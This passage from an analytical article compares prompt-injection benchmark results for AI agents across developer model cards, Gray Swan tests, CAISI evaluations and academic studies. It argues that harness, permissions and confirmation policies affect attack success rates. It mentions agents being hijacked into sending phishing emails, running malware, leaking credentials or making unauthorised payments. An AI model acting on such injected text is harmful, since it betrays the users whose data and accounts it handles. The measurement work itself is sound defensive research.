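The internal test may overstate Astra's robustness, because OpenAI also used GPT-Red to train the model. For its fixed jailbreak tests, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker that had supplied no training data, but it mentions no such precaution for the injection test. In *GPT-Red*, the post that introduced the attacker of the same name, OpenAI presents its realistic case studies separately from its robustness results, so the tests closest to a finished product do not count toward the score.

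It is also unclear what system the 8.5% describes. OpenAI attributes it to a "safeguards-enabled checkpoint", which could mean a saved version of the model running with separate safeguards, or one that OpenAI had trained protections into. OpenAI doesn't say which, or whether GPT-5.6 Sol had the same protection. The figure also combines coding, tool use and computer use, so an operator can't tell what the result was for any one of them.

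Google assesses content safety and advanced capabilities separately in its documentation for Gemini models, according to Kumari in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*. Kurakin and colleagues tested Gemini models against injection with and without Google's protections. The model, the attacker and the scenarios all changed between the two tests, so the results don't show how much the protections contribute.

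### One model, two cards

GPT-5.6 Sol scores 20.0% in Anthropic's card and 27.0% in OpenAI's. Both figures come from Gray Swan benchmarks and measure how often at least one of 15 attempts succeeds. The benchmarks use different lists of attacks, which may explain the whole gap. OpenAI cautions that its comparison values for older models may come from later versions than the ones it launched.

The 2.0% for Opus 5 and the 8.5% for Astra therefore come from two different tests. GPT-5.6 Sol was scored on both, which allows a rough conversion. Astra's 8.5% would be about 6.3% on Anthropic's list (8.5 × 20.0 / 27.0). This assumes that OpenAI's list is harder for every model in the same proportion, and that any safeguards on Astra made no difference.

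Even the robustness ranking within the GPT-5.6 family depends on the test. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives OpenAI's internal results for indirect attacks as 3.77% for Sol, 3.32% for Terra and 2.94% for Luna, with Sol the most vulnerable. In the passage that Schneier on Security quotes from Anthropic's card, Sol is the most robust of the three. The gaps in OpenAI's test are all under one percentage point, so its ranking may not be meaningful.

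### The US evaluation of DeepSeek's models

Governments publish model comparisons too. In its post on the public competition, CAISI summarises its evaluation of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. The evaluation found that DeepSeek's models were more vulnerable to hijacking than leading American models. In some cases, agents using DeepSeek's models were more easily tricked into sending phishing emails, running malware and handing over users' login credentials. The competition results are consistent with this, since participants succeeded against DeepSeek V3.1 in every scenario where they could test it.

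CAISI presents this as a finding about models, and its summary does not describe the prompts, permissions or filters around them. That omission matters less for DeepSeek than it would for a closed product, because DeepSeek's models have open weights, so anyone can download and run them and decide what protections to add. The bare-model result is the right one for an operator who adds none, but it would be a poor guide for someone who runs the same model in a sandbox with a narrow set of tools.

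### How far surroundings change a score

In *ClawSafety*, Wei and colleagues compared harnesses and concluded that safety is a property of the model and harness together. One could go further and argue that only a configuration can be called robust, because a model's results vary with its surroundings, this variation is large compared with the differences between models, and it changes how the models rank. If so, a model's score can't settle which system to deploy.

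The claim that results vary is easy to illustrate and easy to exaggerate. These published figures all belong to Claude Opus 4.5:

| Attack success | What the figure counts |
| --- | --- |
| 0.5% | All attempts by participants in the public competition |
| 2.5% | Replays of competition attacks that had beaten at least one model |
| 4.7% | One attempt on an earlier Gray Swan benchmark |
| 63% | At least one success in 100 attempts on that benchmark |
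| 8.0% | An adaptive attack on a browser agent without safeguards |
| 1.4% | The same attack with improved safeguards |

The 4.7% and 63% come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, and the 2.5% from Dziemian and colleagues. Most of the range from 0.5% to 63% comes from the choice of attacks and the number of attempts. The spread in the Opus 4.6 card has a similar problem, since a coding task and a graphical interface probably require different attacks. The last two rows are the only ones where the test stays the same while the system around the model changes. The sound evidence that this system matters comes from such controlled comparisons, not from the widest ranges.

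Whether the setup around a model matters more than the model itself depends on which models an operator is choosing between. OpenAI tested four models in simulated workplace applications, such as email and sales software, with and without a confirmation policy in their instructions. The policy, which OpenAI's users get by default, lists actions the agent may take only with the user's approval. OpenAI used ambiguous requests and confusing permissions rather than injected text, and counted outcomes such as unauthorised payments and leaked data.

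| Model | Without the policy | With the policy | Share of harmful outcomes remaining |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19.7% | 7.2% | 37% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.8% | 8.0% | 43% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 13.5% | 5.7% | 42% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3.4% | 3.0% | 88% |

Among the three GPT-5.6 models, the policy, a few paragraphs of instructions, mattered more than the choice of model. It lowered the rate by 8 to 13 points, while the models differed by about 6 points without it and 2 with it. But Astra, a next-generation model, did better without the policy than any GPT-5.6 model did with it. *ClawSafety* also found that the choice of model mattered more than the choice of harness.

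### When a ranking carries over

A model ranking stays the same when a configuration change multiplies every model's attack success rate by roughly the same factor. Anthropic's improved browser safeguards nearly did this, reducing each model's rate to between 14% and 20% of its original value. Opus 4.5 was the least vulnerable model in all three columns. The differences among the other three models are small enough that Haiku 4.5's move from second place to last could be chance.

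In Sakib and colleagues' experiment, moving the payload from a tool's output to its description raised the rate for Gemini 3 Flash and lowered it for GPT-4.1, which reversed the two models' ranking.

The difference probably comes from where the change acts. A safeguard outside the model stops some share of attacks whichever model is used. Putting the hostile text in a new location changes what each model must be trained to recognise, and developers train their models differently. If this is right, model rankings should stay fairly stable when an operator adds filters, and less so when the operator adds new sources of text or rewrites the prompt. Two examples are too few to establish this.

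Permissions can make the ranking irrelevant. Suppose one version of the bug-report assistant uses a model with a 2% attack success rate on some benchmark and has a token for all the company's projects. Another version uses a model with a 20% rate and has a token for the public project only. The second version can't leak private code even when an attacker misleads it, but it would probably apply more wrong labels. The better choice depends on which of these harms the company wants to prevent, and neither score includes that information.

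### The case for model scores

The public competition is the best evidence that a model's score is meaningful on its own. Most models faced about 130 to 160 attackers each, and their ranking stayed largely stable as attempts accumulated. The attack success rate was 17 times higher for the least robust model than for the most robust. The Claude models had similar rates (0.5% for Opus 4.5, 1.0% for Sonnet 4.5 and 1.3% for Haiku 4.5), which suggests that a developer's training methods strongly affect robustness.

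The type of agent made much less difference than the model did. Across all models, Dziemian and colleagues found that attacks succeeded 4.82% of the time against agents that call tools, 3.13% against those that operate a computer and 2.51% against coding agents. Gemini 2.5 Pro did not follow this order, with rates of 16.2% in computer use and 8.9% in tool use. The paper describes tool use as the most vulnerable setting for every model except Claude Opus 4.5, but these figures make Gemini a second exception. The highest rate for Opus 4.5, 1.1% in computer use, was still far below both Gemini rates.

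The ranking also held up when the organisers replayed successful attacks on every model. Claude models remained the most robust overall, followed by Grok 4 and the GPT models. Attacks succeeded 2.5% of the time against Opus 4.5 and 53% against Qwen3 VL 235B. Extended reasoning, a setting operators can often change, lowered the rate for Kimi K2 from 35% to 30%, a small effect compared with the 50-point gap between Opus 4.5 and Qwen3 VL. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the main exception. It had the highest rate in the competition, but its 45% rate in the replay was lower than those of Qwen3 VL and Amazon's Nova 1 Premier.

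The competition, though, tested every model on the same prepared conversations with its vendor's filters off. The results show that models differ under those conditions, but not how much an operator could change the outcome with other prompts or permissions. Dziemian and colleagues warn against reading the rates as measures of security in real deployments, because participants spread their effort unevenly. Because some attacks worked on many models, they also recommend system designs that limit what agents can do and keep untrusted text from steering them.

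A company choosing among a dozen models can't test each one in every configuration, so it still needs somewhere to start. CAISI argues that comparative benchmarks help users understand the risks of the models they might adopt. A common test by an outside company suits this purpose better than developers' own cards. Gray Swan publishes such results in its Frontier Hazard Tracker and, by its own account, pays for the assessments and controls the conclusions. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*, relaying a TechCrunch report, puts the chance of a successful injection across 15 attacks at 2.3% for Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

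A gap that wide justifies dropping the second model from a shortlist for an agent that reads strangers' text, unless strict permissions make its mistakes harmless. Gemini 4 Argon's low figure supports a much weaker conclusion, because a persistent swarm attack by Kurakin and colleagues succeeded against the same model in a third of scenarios. Differences of a few points between the leading models are even less informative, since changing the attack list moved GPT-5.6 Sol's score by 7 points.

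Scores also go out of date quickly. OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November, less than eleven weeks after the card for GPT-6 Astra. An operator who chose a model in September because of its score may be running its successor by Christmas, with the same prompt and tools but a different level of resistance to malicious inputs.

### What official guidance asks for

CAISI's advice deals more with how to attack a system than with how to describe it. Its 2025 post on agent hijacking argues for testing with new attacks and repeated attempts. Its post on the competition calls for evaluations that adapt as attackers do, and describes the range of possible attacks and their transfer between models as open problems. It does not list what an assessor should disclose about the harness, prompt or permissions.

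A published score needs to state the benchmark's version as well as its name. *AgentDojo-Inspect* (2025), from the U.S. AI Safety Institute (now CAISI), is a modified copy of AgentDojo that fixes bugs, removes some low-quality tasks, and adds bulk data-theft attacks and a command-line environment. Most of the bug fixes and the data-theft attacks were later added to the original. Two assessors who both report a result "on AgentDojo" may therefore have used different tasks, and only one may have tested whether an attacker can run programs.

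The list quoted earlier from *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, a research paper and not an official standard, covers much more of the configuration than OpenAI's account of the Gray Swan result for Astra, which gives the model, the number of attacks and the number of attempts, but not the harness version, the agents' permissions or the reasoning setting. For the bug-report assistant, a statement covering everything on the list would take only a few lines. It might state, with invented figures, that planted reports caused 15 wrong labels and no leaks in 500 runs on a named model version, with a given prompt and harness, a token limited to one public project and a cap of ten tool calls. Anyone who later changed the token or the prompt could then see which part of the result no longer applied.
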